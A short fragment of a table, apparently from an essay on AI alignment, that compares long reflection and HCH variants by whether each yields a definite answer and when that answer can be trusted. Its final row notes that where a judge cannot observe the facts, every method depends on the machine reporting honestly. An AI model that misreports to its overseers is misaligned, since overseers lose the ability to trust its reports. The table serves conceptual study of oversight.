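| A question about what is worth valuing | Long reflection | Not if the person never settles, or settles differently by different routes | Only if reflection doesn't change what the person cares about |
| A question that each copy passes on to the next | HCH without a limit | No, there may be no verdict or several | No |
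| A question that the copies can divide up | HCH with a fixed number of levels | Yes | Only if the copies reason well and don't share a mistake |
| A claim about something the judge can't observe | Any of these methods | Yes, if the judge has to decide | Only if the machine reports honestly |
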